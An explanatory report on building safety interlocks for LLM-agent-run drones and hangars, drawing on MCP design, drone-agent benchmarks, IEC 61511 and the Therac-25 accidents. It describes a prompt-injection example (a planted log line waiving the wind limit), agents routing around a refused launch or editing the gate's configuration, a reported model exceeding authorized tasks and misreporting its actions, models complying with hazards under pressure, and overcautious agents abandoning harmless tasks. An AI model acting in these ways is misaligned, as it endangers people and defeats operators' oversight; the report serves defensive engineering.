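# Safety interlocks for drones and hangars run by a language-model agent

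## What is a safety interlock in an agent system that runs drones and hangars?

A safety interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action unless stated physical conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven's interlock keeps it from heating while the door is open, whatever time the cook has set. A drone system needs one too when a language model chooses what the aircraft should do next. The interlock blocks a launch when it is too windy or too cold, even if the model requests it.

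Many of these drones are kept in a hangar, a weatherproof box where they charge, take off and land. Many product names use the word "dock" instead. Operators have usually run such sites from dashboards, but FlytBase, which sells software for drones and docks, now also offers a chat box called FlytBase Copilot. According to FlytBase, a user can type, for example, a request to send a drone to a gate, wait until something enters the zone, photograph it and email a report. Copilot then matches the request to the site, prompts the user for missing details, shows the plan and runs it only after the user confirms.

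The running example is a smaller job, in which an operator asks an agent to inspect a fence. The maker rates the drone for take-off and landing in wind up to 12 m/s, but the gauge on the hangar reads 13 m/s (both figures are invented). The request is reasonable, and the operator, who may be in another town, has no particular reason to think about the wind. Some part of the system still has to stop the launch.

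### Interlocks, permissives, trips and failsafes

According to the FDA's *Microwave Ovens*, a US federal standard requires microwave ovens to have two independent interlock systems that stop the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door. The State of Oregon adds that the standard also requires a monitoring system that shuts the oven down if one or both interlocks fail.

Factories distinguish between conditions for starting an action and conditions for continuing it. A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action may start. LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* describes a large furnace whose control system will not light the burners until switches show that the fuel pressure is neither too high nor too low, air is flowing from the fan, and the exhaust damper and access door are in position. For the fence inspection, "wind at or below 12 m/s"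 is a permissive, and 12 m/s is its threshold, the measured value above which it fails.

A trip is an automatic protective action triggered when something crosses a limit during operation. Inst Tools, a trade site for instrumentation engineers, explains how it differs from a permissive using a pump and its suction valve. The permissive prevents the pump from starting until the valve is open. The trip stops the pump if the valve closes while the pump is running. Even if the valve reopens, the pump stays stopped until an operator resets the trip.

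The meaning of "interlock" varies by industry. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial data exchange, defines an interlock in subsea equipment as a control permissive that exists "to prevent or warn" against undesired commands, and it lets operators with enough access override some of them. That is sensible when the operator is an engineer with a reason. In an agent system, however, the model can use any override that a tool call can reach, and a warning only gives the model more text to process while leaving the action available. This report therefore uses "interlock" only for a mechanism that prevents the action.

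In aviation, a failsafe is a recovery action, such as returning or landing, that the autopilot takes without being told to. The autopilot is the firmware on the aircraft that stabilises it and carries out flight commands. A typical failsafe makes the drone hover or fly home when the radio link drops. The analogy with factory machines is weaker here, because a pump or an oven is safe once it is off, whereas a drone at 40 metres falls if its motors stop. Refusing a launch is similar to refusing to light a furnace, but responding to a gust in mid-flight is harder because every available response involves more flying.

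### From a sentence to the motors

The most fully documented chain from a language model to a drone is DroneServer, an open-source system described in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) flew it in simulation and on three real quadcopters. It has no hangar, and its numerical limits cover altitude, speed and position. The fence example adds a hangar and a wind check to their design.

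The operator's sentence goes first to the agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose the next step and carries out the tool calls the model requests. The agent sends the model the sentence and a list of available tools. DroneServer has 98 tools, and their descriptions add about 22,000 tokens (the word fragments that models take as input) to every request.

The choice of tools affects what can go wrong. Ramos Silva and Burke added an explicit tool for waiting and monitoring because a model without one will issue a take-off command and immediately follow it with a command to fly to a waypoint. The aircraft can then hit the ground before it has gained height.

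The model settles what to attempt. Its output is a tool call, a structured request with a function name and arguments, which other software executes or refuses. An invented one for the fence job, in the form in which the agent would forward it and without its identifying fields, looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "launch_drone",
    "arguments": { "drone": "north-1", "mission": "fence-inspection" }
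  }
}
```

At this point the model has only produced a few words in a fixed format. It has no connection to the aircraft or the hangar, so a launch will follow only if the software that receives those words acts on them.

The format comes from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server is the program that offers the tools and forwards accepted calls to drones and hangars. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the server publishes a list of its tools, with each one's name, plain-language description and parameter schema. The agent fetches the list, passes it to the model and sends the model's calls back to the server, so any agent that supports the protocol can use any such server.

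The Model Context Protocol carries the call but does not supply the interlock. Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled", requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. A schema can check that the drone's name is text and that the mission argument is present, but the call above would pass that check in any wind because it includes no wind data. Whoever builds the tool server has to add the checks on physical conditions.

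On 28 July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a revision of the standard that removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request now carries its own protocol version and can reach any copy of the server. A builder can no longer base a safety decision on the connection, for example by relying on a wind check made when the client logged in. DroneServer predates the revision, but Ramos Silva and Burke designed it to validate each command against the vehicle's live state when the call arrives, and a wind check needs to work the same way.

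The gate is the part of the tool server that checks every tool call before anything reaches a device. In the fence example, the gate reads the hangar gauge, compares 13 with 12 and refuses the call. Safety engineers call this a demand, meaning an occasion when the interlock has to act to prevent harm. The gate should also refuse the call if the gauge returns no reading, which engineers call failing closed.

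The refusal comes back as an ordinary tool result with an error flag, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the agent show such errors to the model so that it can correct its mistake. The model might then report the wind to the operator or propose a later flight. It might also send the same call again, but the interlock would refuse it again if the wind were still 13 m/s.

These checks add no noticeable delay. Across 80,551 calls in simulation, DroneServer's full sequence of checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, while a complete tool call from a model took a median of 211 milliseconds on one of the two autopilots tested and 377 on the other. The checks did not include reading a weather gauge, and a slow sensor could add to the total, but comparing a reading with a limit takes a computer very little time.

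Suppose instead that the gauge reads 8 m/s. The tool server accepts the call and sends instructions to the hangar and the aircraft. The hangar opens its lid and reports when the lid is clear. The server communicates with the aircraft over MAVLink, a lightweight messaging protocol. It sends commands to arm the motors, take off or fly to a coordinate, and the aircraft sends back its position, battery level and flight mode. ArduPilot and PX4, the two dominant open-source autopilots, both use MAVLink, so a tool server written for it works with most aircraft that run open-source autopilots, though not with every manufacturer's aircraft.

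From there the autopilot works alone, and much faster. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* describes a cycle that runs 400 times a second on Pixhawk, a common flight-control board. In each cycle, the firmware converts the difference between the aircraft's target and actual angles into a target rotation rate, then converts the error in rotation rate into a motor command. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows the same nested arrangement, with position control in an outer loop. These loops keep the aircraft level in a gust, but they don't determine whether the flight should have begun.

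The model needs roughly a second for each decision, and in that time the autopilot corrects the aircraft some 400 times. Models are also bad at timing their actions. In 110 simulated flights, Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven model configurations to take a drone up and hold it steady for about ten seconds. The holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, with a median of 8.3, and only 26 flights came within two seconds of the requested time. The models had no clock and no reliable way to wait, so time passed only while they made further calls. Software below the model therefore has to handle anything with a deadline, including the response to a sudden gust.

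Once the aircraft is up, it may not need the agent. DroneServer can load a whole route into the autopilot. In one simulated flight of 37.8 minutes, run by a fixed script with no language model, the controlling program was absent for four minutes while the aircraft continued its survey. For the fence inspection, the launch call is unusually important because refusing it does less harm than any later decision the agent could make. The drone stays dry in its box, and the inspection is late.

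### Limits in the prompt and limits in the gate

An engineer can give this system a wind limit in two ways, which can look the same to the operator. One is to write "never launch above 12 m/s" into the agent's standing instructions. The model reads this text along with everything else, and may well hold back on most windy days as a result. The other is to put the comparison in the gate, which blocks a launch in 13 m/s wind whether or not the model was given the rule. Only the check in the gate is an interlock, but it is sensible to do both, since a model that is given the limit wastes fewer calls.

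Some arrangements fall in between, and they deserve suspicion. A limit in a tool's description ("use only in light wind") is stored on the server, but it is still text for the model. A confirmation button, such as the one FlytBase describes for Copilot, usefully requires a person's approval, but a person in a hurry can approve a launch in 13 m/s wind. FlytBase also lists dock and drone weather among the conditions a Copilot workflow can wait for, but this protects only workflows where someone has included the condition. An interlock also has to cover launches where nobody thought to include it.

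A check written in code can also fail if the model supplies its input. Suppose a launch tool has a parameter for the current wind speed, and the gate compares that value with a limit of 12 m/s. If the model enters 9 m/s from a stale forecast when the wind is 13 m/s, the gate will open the hangar. The gate has to read the wind speed directly from the gauge.

The threshold needs the same protection. One of the ten standard missions in Ramos Silva and Burke's study has the model look up a speed setting in the autopilot, raise it by 10, prove that the change took effect and then restore the old value. The mission is harmless, but it shows that the model can change a limit stored in firmware if the tool server offers a tool for writing settings. Their server treats changes to safety-relevant settings as critical and requires an extra confirmation. It also keeps a geofence, a boundary the aircraft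 may not cross, separate from the one in the firmware, partly because a single setting can switch off the firmware's geofence without any visible error.

For the fence inspection, the agent must not be able to change the gauge reading, the 12 m/s limit or the switch that enables the check through any tool call. The operator can still lower the limit to 10 m/s for the winter by editing the gate's configuration with credentials the agent does not hold.

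## Why not leave the limits to the language model?

Engineers have to write a gate, connect it to the gauge and keep its thresholds correct for every aircraft in the fleet. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no work, and current models follow most such sentences. Several research groups have therefore put the limits in the model's prompt or given them to a second model, and some of their results are good.

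### Writing the limits into the prompt

*AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) presents a thorough version of the prompt approach. The system turns a short request into a Python program that flies the drone. Before the model writes the program, the system gives it a fixed block of text containing the programming interface, worked examples and operating bounds such as altitude limits. It then adds facts about the job, including the drone's speed limit and battery endurance, the available image-analysis software, and the obstacles and flight corridors on site.

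Across five missions, including a delivery round and a radio-tower inspection, the programs succeeded in 8% of runs with the fixed block alone and in all 25 runs with all the extra facts added. A run counted as a success only if the drone did the job and kept within its altitude and boundary limits. When Astu and Simmhan left out the facts about the site, the delivery programs could not reliably avoid obstacles.

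These figures show that a model plans better when it is given the limits, but they do not show how often it breaks a limit it has been given. Much of the improvement came from listing the image-analysis software, which has nothing to do with safety. Even with 25 successes in 25 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 87%, according to the study's 95% interval. None of the missions tested a wind or temperature limit. Astu and Simmhan write that AeroGen "is not a formal safety controller" and advise operators to keep pre-flight checks, geofences and emergency stops.

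### Correcting the model during the mission

AeroGen's model writes its program once, before take-off. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), the model instead keeps working throughout the flight, and ordinary code adds to its prompt when something goes wrong. For example, if the model tries to end the mission while a drone is still in the air, the code inserts a short instruction to check the drones' state and complete the missing steps. The team wrote these corrections after seeing how early runs failed, and can add more as new failures appear without writing new control code for each mission.

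Iannoli and colleagues tested six models on ten simulated drones, with ten runs per model for each mission. When the task was to cover an area using a planning tool, GLM 4.7 succeeded every time and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of runs. GPT-5.2 often failed because it reached the planned positions but did not land and disarm the drones, which is one of the situations the corrections target. Iannoli and colleagues credit the corrections with making the system more reliable, but they did not run the same missions without them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

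Another of their missions resembles a wind check. The model had to collect readings from three humidity sensors and a temperature sensor, then turn on irrigation if humidity was below 57% or the temperature was above 30 °C. GLM 4.7 applied the rule correctly in every run. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended to miss cases where irrigation was needed.

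The readings called for irrigation about half the time, so a program that always irrigated would have done at least as well as either model. Ten runs is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, the decision only required comparing two averages with two thresholds, which one line of code does correctly every time. The temperature threshold controlled a sprinkler rather than a flight, and all the simulations had clear, stable weather.

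### Screening commands with a second model

An older idea is to have one model check another's work. In *How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?*, Althobaiti, Ayala and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write drone code and a second copy, trained further on labelled examples, to classify that code as safe or unsafe. Only code labelled safe would run. They stored Australian drone rules as a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts such as "drone, must not fly higher than, 120 metres", and turned these facts into sentences for the second model's prompt.

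This arrangement can block a command, unlike a rule in the first model's prompt. It can also handle rules that are awkward to write as a formula, such as keeping away from crowds. But the second model judged only 70% of 80 test samples correctly. It let through 12 of the 40 unsafe samples and blocked 12 of the 40 safe ones.

The second model classified all eight altitude samples correctly and did worst on crowds. The altitude rule is also the easiest of these to enforce with an ordinary comparison. The prompt included a rule to fly only in good weather, but the test had no weather samples. The second model was given only the code, which contains no wind reading, so it could not have applied that rule anyway.

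A current model would probably score higher. But it could still share the first model's mistakes, because both work from much the same text, so it would not be an independent layer of protection.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not a constraint

A language model generates output one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software running the model picks one. Adding "never launch above 12 m/s" to the prompt changes those probabilities. In a 13 m/s wind, the rule may make a launch call very unlikely, but the model can still output one.

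Without a gate, each bad request from the model can become a launch, and even a small error rate can make a bad request likely over a year. Suppose a model wrongly requests a launch on 1% of the occasions when the wind is too strong, and a busy site has 200 such occasions a year (both figures are invented). If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad request in the year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

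Even a model that always followed the rule could apply it to the wrong wind speed. It receives wind speeds only as text, which might be a reading from earlier in the conversation, a forecast or a number the model made up. In simulation, AeroGen's radio-tower inspection lasted 57 minutes and was flown entirely by a program written before take-off, so any wind figure in the prompt would have been about an hour old by the end. Astu and Simmhan list outdated information about the site among the problems their system does not guarantee against.

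Other text that the model reads can also lead it to break the rule. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in the model's data so that the model will obey it as an instruction. For the fence inspection, it might be a line in a maintenance log claiming that the manager has waived today's wind limit. Checking the format of tool calls does little to stop this. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests on small controllers in which the Model Context Protocol's ordinary schema validation rejected 1% of prompt-injection attempts. A stricter scheme, which also specified what each device could do and the allowed range of values, rejected 78%.

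A language model can recognise an attack and still respond unsafely. In *α³-SecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on drone agents, GPT-5.2 scored 0.99 for detecting attacks but only 0.41 for falling back to safe behaviour. It made 48 unsafe tool calls in 96 episodes. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no unsafe calls in 98 episodes but made 194 hallucinated ones.

### How models handle physical hazards

*Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) presents an early benchmark for drone control, with more than 400 instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 94% on basic flying tasks but only 12.5% on recognising and avoiding danger. Adding examples of safe behaviour to its prompt raised the second score to 87%.

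Accidental hazards were harder to catch than deliberate attacks. One instruction was to take off, fly above a car and land, which could mean landing on the car. The 13-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama both refused only about 42% of such instructions, although the larger one refused over 85% of deliberate attacks. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Launching for a fence inspection in a 13 m/s wind is also an accidental hazard, because nothing in the request sounds dangerous.

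These models are long out of date, and newer ones do much better on some tests. *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested models on drone missions carried out through conversation. Several scored at least 0.95 for both completing the mission and following the safety policy. This is the best evidence for trusting the model, although scores for coping with a poor connection fell by as much as 30–40% when the link degraded.

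*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested even newer models, using a simulated robot arm instead of a drone. Each of the eleven tasks combined a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as an instruction to put away a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions was 14% when Alt asked in chat what a robot should do, and 47% when the models controlled the arm.

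The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%. So a team that tests its drone agent by asking in chat whether it would launch in high wind could get a badly misleading answer.

In 73% of unsafe episodes, the models flagged the hazard and then acted anyway. In one task, DeepSeek found that a sample was a Salmonella culture and declined to put it in a fridge meant for reagents. The operator replied that the fridge would be fine but gave no new information about the hazard, and the model complied in nine of ten episodes.

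A drone operator who types "it's fine, just go" would put the same kind of pressure on an agent without meaning any harm. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each of the robot's actions against the laboratory's records, which is close to what a gate does.

### Will stronger models make the gate unnecessary?

The results for the strongest models in Alt's tests give this objection some support. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol acted unsafely in at most 10% of hazardous episodes in any setting, and neither ever gave in when the operator pushed back. A later model might never request a launch in a 13 m/s wind.

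A more capable language model is not automatically safer. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models robot-planning tasks with dangers that the models had to infer from the context. Among the 18 open-source models, each tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of tasks with a workable plan, but only 4.5 points to the share in which the model avoided the danger.

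Zhang and colleagues found that a simple product fits the results closely:

S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks for which the model produces a workable plan, SI is the share in which it avoids the danger whether or not the plan works, and S is the share it completes safely. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F of 99.6% and an SI of 71.6%, which gives an S of about 71%. More than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. When F is this close to 100%, S can rise much only if the model gets better at avoiding danger.

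Training can improve that too. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, reached an SI of 81%, while no open-source model exceeded 57%. The wind limit is also easier than these tasks, because the operator can tell the model the limit.

A newer model can also be worse at respecting limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through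 obstacles. For an agent trying to finish a fence inspection, a wind limit is one of those obstacles.

Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that did well in Alt's tests, was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. None of these tests involved drones, so they give little indication of how often either model would ignore a wind limit, but they show why an operator can't assume that the next model will respect the limit as well as the last.

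However capable a model is, it can make the wrong decision if it receives an old wind reading. Operators also change models often, and if the wind limit depends on the model, they have to test it again after every change. The comparison in the gate stays the same when the model changes. If a future model never makes a bad request, the operator will have paid for some engineering and a little maintenance for a gate it rarely needs.

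### What the model still contributes

A gate can block a launch, but it can't plan a better one. A language model given the limit can use the forecast to suggest flying at four o'clock, or plan a shorter route that gets the drone home before the wind rises.

Models keep to a limit more often when they have a safe way to finish the job. When Alt added a safe alternative to the scene, the rate of unsafe actions during robot control fell from 40% to 25%. This is a reason to give a drone site's agent a tool for rescheduling flights, or access to a fixed camera that can inspect part of the fence.

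The model's own refusals are unreliable but still useful. The gate enforces only the conditions that someone has put into it, while the model may notice a hazard that nobody wrote a check for, such as a technician leaning over the hangar in a camera image.

Too much caution is also a problem. In Alt's robot-control tests, GPT-6 Astra left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, though across all models, some unfinished tasks followed failed robot actions. An overly cautious drone agent might cancel inspections when the wind is well within the limit.

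With a gate in place, the prompt doesn't need to make the model overly cautious about wind. It can include the 12 m/s limit, the fact that the gate will take its own reading, and an instruction to request the launch whenever the latest reading is within the limit. The drone then still inspects the fence on a day with 11 m/s of wind.

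## Why does safety engineering separate control from protection?

Chemical plants and oil refineries usually have one system that runs the process and another that stops it. The control system holds temperature, pressure and flow at the values the operators want. The safety system does nothing until a reading crosses a limit, and then it shuts a valve or cuts the heat. On a drone site, the agent acts as the control system and the gate acts as the safety system.

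The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes two standards on such safety systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. The requirements described here come from the 2003 text of IEC 61511, as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009). The IEC (2016) has since issued a newer edition.

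### Why plants keep two systems

Under IEC 61511, a plant's owner can keep the control system separate enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety system, or use one system for both control and safety. If one system does both, all the hardware and software that could interfere with a safety function must meet the safety standard too.

With a language model, only the first option is realistic. Qualifying the model would mean showing how it responds to any text that might reach it, and engineers have no accepted method for that. One rule in the 2003 text lets an ordinary industrial controller qualify for mid-level safety work partly on its past record, but only if an assessor confirms that it uses no artificial intelligence.

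Separation also reduces the retesting needed after changes, both in plants and on drone sites. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, notes that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems.

The guide sorts plants by how much their control and safety systems share. In an air-gapped plant, the safety system has its own controller, network and engineering tools, often from a different supplier. An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between the two systems. In an integrated plant, the controllers are still separate but share a network, and sometimes the workstation engineers use to edit both. In a common architecture, control and safety run in the same controller.

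A gate inside the tool server is separate from the model, but it runs in the same program as the code that sends commands to the drone. This is closest to the common architecture, which the 61508 Association says may need significant extra technical and organisational measures. A repository that holds both the tools and the gate is a modern equivalent of the shared workstation. If a team lets a coding agent edit it, a routine request to tidy the code could change the wind check.

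### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known case of software replacing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built to treat shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

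X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of the energy. In electron treatment, magnets spread the weaker beam. A turntable rotated the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 could work without their computers, which were added for convenience, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the hardware safeguards. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

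In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed "x" for X-rays, changed it to "e" for electrons and carried on, all within about eight seconds. The software took about that long to set the machine's bending magnets, and a programming error made it miss any edit after the first part of that period. Another part of the program did register the change and positioned the turntable for electrons, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

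The doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The chambers that measured radiation had saturated, so the console showed a dose far below the prescribed one, along with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. In April, the same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal overdose of a second patient at the same clinic.

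The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While the operator set up the treatment, the software ran a routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

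That check was a software interlock, much like a gate. It could work hundreds of times and then fail on the next pass, so a tester would have been very unlikely to catch the fault.

The Therac-20 contained the same editing error that caused the Tyler deaths on the Therac-25. A physicist at a radiotherapy school in Chicago noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on the school's Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made unusual edits, the software set the machine up wrongly, and the hardware stopped the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways too, but the comparison clearly illustrates how an independent interlock can keep a software error from harming anyone.

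In September 1985, after the second accident with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, a consultant hired by a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. The manufacturer, AECL, did not install one at the time, and four more overdoses followed. In 1987, AECL announced a hardware interlock for the turntable and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

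Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also advise treating software as a single component, so that no one software error can cause a catastrophe. By that standard, five wind checks in the same tool server are one layer of protection, because one bad update can disable them all. If the hangar's own controller blocks opening in high wind, the builder should leave that function on after adding the gate.

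Moving a check into hardware does not help if the check is wrong. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A gate can correctly compare the wind reading with the launch limit and still allow a dangerous launch if the gauge reports a ten-minute average and the drone meets a 17 m/s gust.

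### A check that the agent cannot get round

The plant standard is mostly about equipment that breaks. A language model can also produce a call that bypasses a working check, either by accident or through prompt injection. Computer security has dealt with this problem since the 1970s.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described what engineers now call a reference monitor. This is the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may use a particular file or device. It must check every request, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

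A designer who tries to check every request can easily miss a way to trigger an action. Suppose the gate checks the wind when the model calls `launch_drone`, but the tool server also has tools for arming the motors, taking off and starting a stored route. After a refusal, a model still working on the inspection may call those instead. The wind check therefore has to cover every call that could get a grounded drone into the air.

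Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, apply the same rule to every access and warn about reusing the result of an earlier check. The gate therefore needs a fresh wind reading for each call.

An agent without a tool for changing the limit may still be able to alter the gate, because many agents can run shell commands or edit files. If such an agent runs on the same computer as the gate, with the same permissions, it could rewrite the gate's configuration or stop the program. The builder can prevent this by running the gate under a separate account or, better, on a separate machine.

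The gate should be small because faults in a protection system rarely show up in ordinary use. On a calm day, a broken wind check and a working one both allow the launch, so finding the fault requires reading the code and testing each branch. An engineer can do this for a short program that reads a gauge and compares two numbers, but not for a language model.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend basing decisions on permission instead of exclusion, so that access is denied unless some condition allows it. This choice can affect what a launch gate does when the wind reading is missing. Some programs record a missing reading as NaN ("not a number"), and in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A gate that refuses the launch `if wind > 12` will therefore allow it when the reading is missing, while a gate that allows the launch only `if wind <=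 12` will refuse it.

The two traditions differ slightly. A reference monitor puts the decision in one small mechanism, while plant engineers prefer several independent layers in case one fails. A drone site can follow both by keeping the gate small and putting another simple check beneath it, but this works only if the two checks don't fail together.

### How often two checks fail together

Plant engineers measure a protective function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. IEC 61511 divides this probability into four ranges, called safety integrity levels.

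| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The standard requires another scale, dangerous failures per hour, for protection that works continuously. Engineers can't rate an ordinary control system that does not meet the safety standards even at level 1. They may credit it with less than a tenfold reduction in risk, and they have to consider that it may have caused the dangerous event. The same caution applies to a language model's own restraint, since the model is the source of the bad request.

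Suppose an agent requests a launch in excessive wind 20 times a year, and two separate checks each wrongly allow it on 1 demand in 100. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the checks fail independently, the expected number of unsafe launches a year is:

U = D × p₁ × p₂ = 20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002

D is the number of demands per year, and p₁ and p₂ are the two checks' probabilities of failure on demand. The result is one unsafe launch in 500 years, which seems very safe.

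Now suppose both checks read the same gauge, and on 1 demand in 200 the gauge shows a safe wind speed when the wind is too strong. Both checks then pass the launch, however well their code works. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If c is the probability of the gauge fault, and p₁ and p₂ cover all other faults, the formula becomes:

U = D × [c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂] = 20 × [0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001] ≈ 0.10

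That is about one unsafe launch every ten years, or 50 times as many as before. The gauge accounts for 98% of these launches. Making both checks ten times more reliable, or adding a third check that reads the same gauge, barely changes the result.

Giving each check its own gauge helps much more. If the gauges fail independently, each check wrongly allows a launch on about 1.5% of demands, and the expected number of unsafe launches falls to about 0.0045 a year, or about one every 220 years.

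Two gauges may still fail from the same cause. Ice can jam both, and a wall can shelter both from the wind. If a tenth of each gauge's faults affect both at once, the figure rises to about 0.014 a year. Placing the gauges apart and using two different types would reduce these shared faults. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires an assessment of protective layers to consider both physical separation and diversity. A shared configuration file is another common cause of failure, since a wrong limit in it defeats both checks whatever the gauges read.

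IEC 61511 normally forbids a plant to use the same device for control and safety if one fault in it could both cause a dangerous situation and stop the safety system from responding, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A drone site can easily create this problem by giving the agent the same wind reading that the safety interlock uses. If the gauge reads too low, the agent may launch a drone in dangerous wind and the interlock may not stop it.

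For example, suppose the wind is too strong for 200 scheduled flights a year. A fairly careful model sees the high reading and requests a launch for only 20 of them. The gauge wrongly shows a safe wind for 1 in 200 of these flights, or about one a year. The model then requests the launch because the reading looks safe, and both checks pass the request. The site should therefore expect about one unsafe launch a year, not 0.1.

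The model should still receive the reading, because it needs it to plan. But at least one check should use a separate gauge that doesn't feed the model, so that a single faulty reading can't cause both a launch request and its approval.

Leveson argues that nobody can assign a probability to a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough about a flaw to do so could fix it. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. AECL's early safety analysis put the chance of the Therac-25's computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and gave no justification for the number.

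Her objection applies to the 1-in-100 figures above. If a programmer stores the limit as 23 knots and compares it with a reading in metres per second, the check fails every time the wind is between 12 and 23 m/s, not on 1 demand in 100. So the calculation can't predict how many unsafe launches a site will have. It is still useful for comparing designs, because the shared gauge remains the weak point across a wide range of assumptions about the code.

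### A drone in the air has no off switch

IEC 61511 requires the designer to define a safe state for each safety function. In a plant, the safe state is usually a shutdown, such as a closed fuel valve or a stopped pump. Designers often make a loss of power lead to the same state. For example, electric current can hold a fuel valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the controller loses power or someone cuts the cable.

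A launch check can work in the same way. The hangar must be receiving a fresh permission signal from the gate to release a drone for take-off. If the gate crashes, the cable breaks or the gauge stops sending readings, the signal stops and the drone stays in the hangar. Designers don't have to foresee each fault, because they all lead to the same safe result.

Cutting the power to a flying drone makes it fall. If equipment does not reach a safe state when it loses power, the standard requires the designer to make sure that the system detects a broken circuit or a loss of power, and to provide a backup supply such as a battery. Such equipment is a special case in a plant, but a drone is in this position for its whole flight, and its battery is usually its only power supply.

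Emergency stops don't transfer well to drones either. The standard normally requires a manual control, such as a stop button, that works independently of the safety system's controller. In a plant, people can press that button at the first sign of trouble. A drone's operator also needs a control that bypasses the agent, but it should usually make the drone land or return instead of stopping the motors. The best response depends on the wind, the battery and the ground below, so an engineer can't wire in one safe state for every flight.

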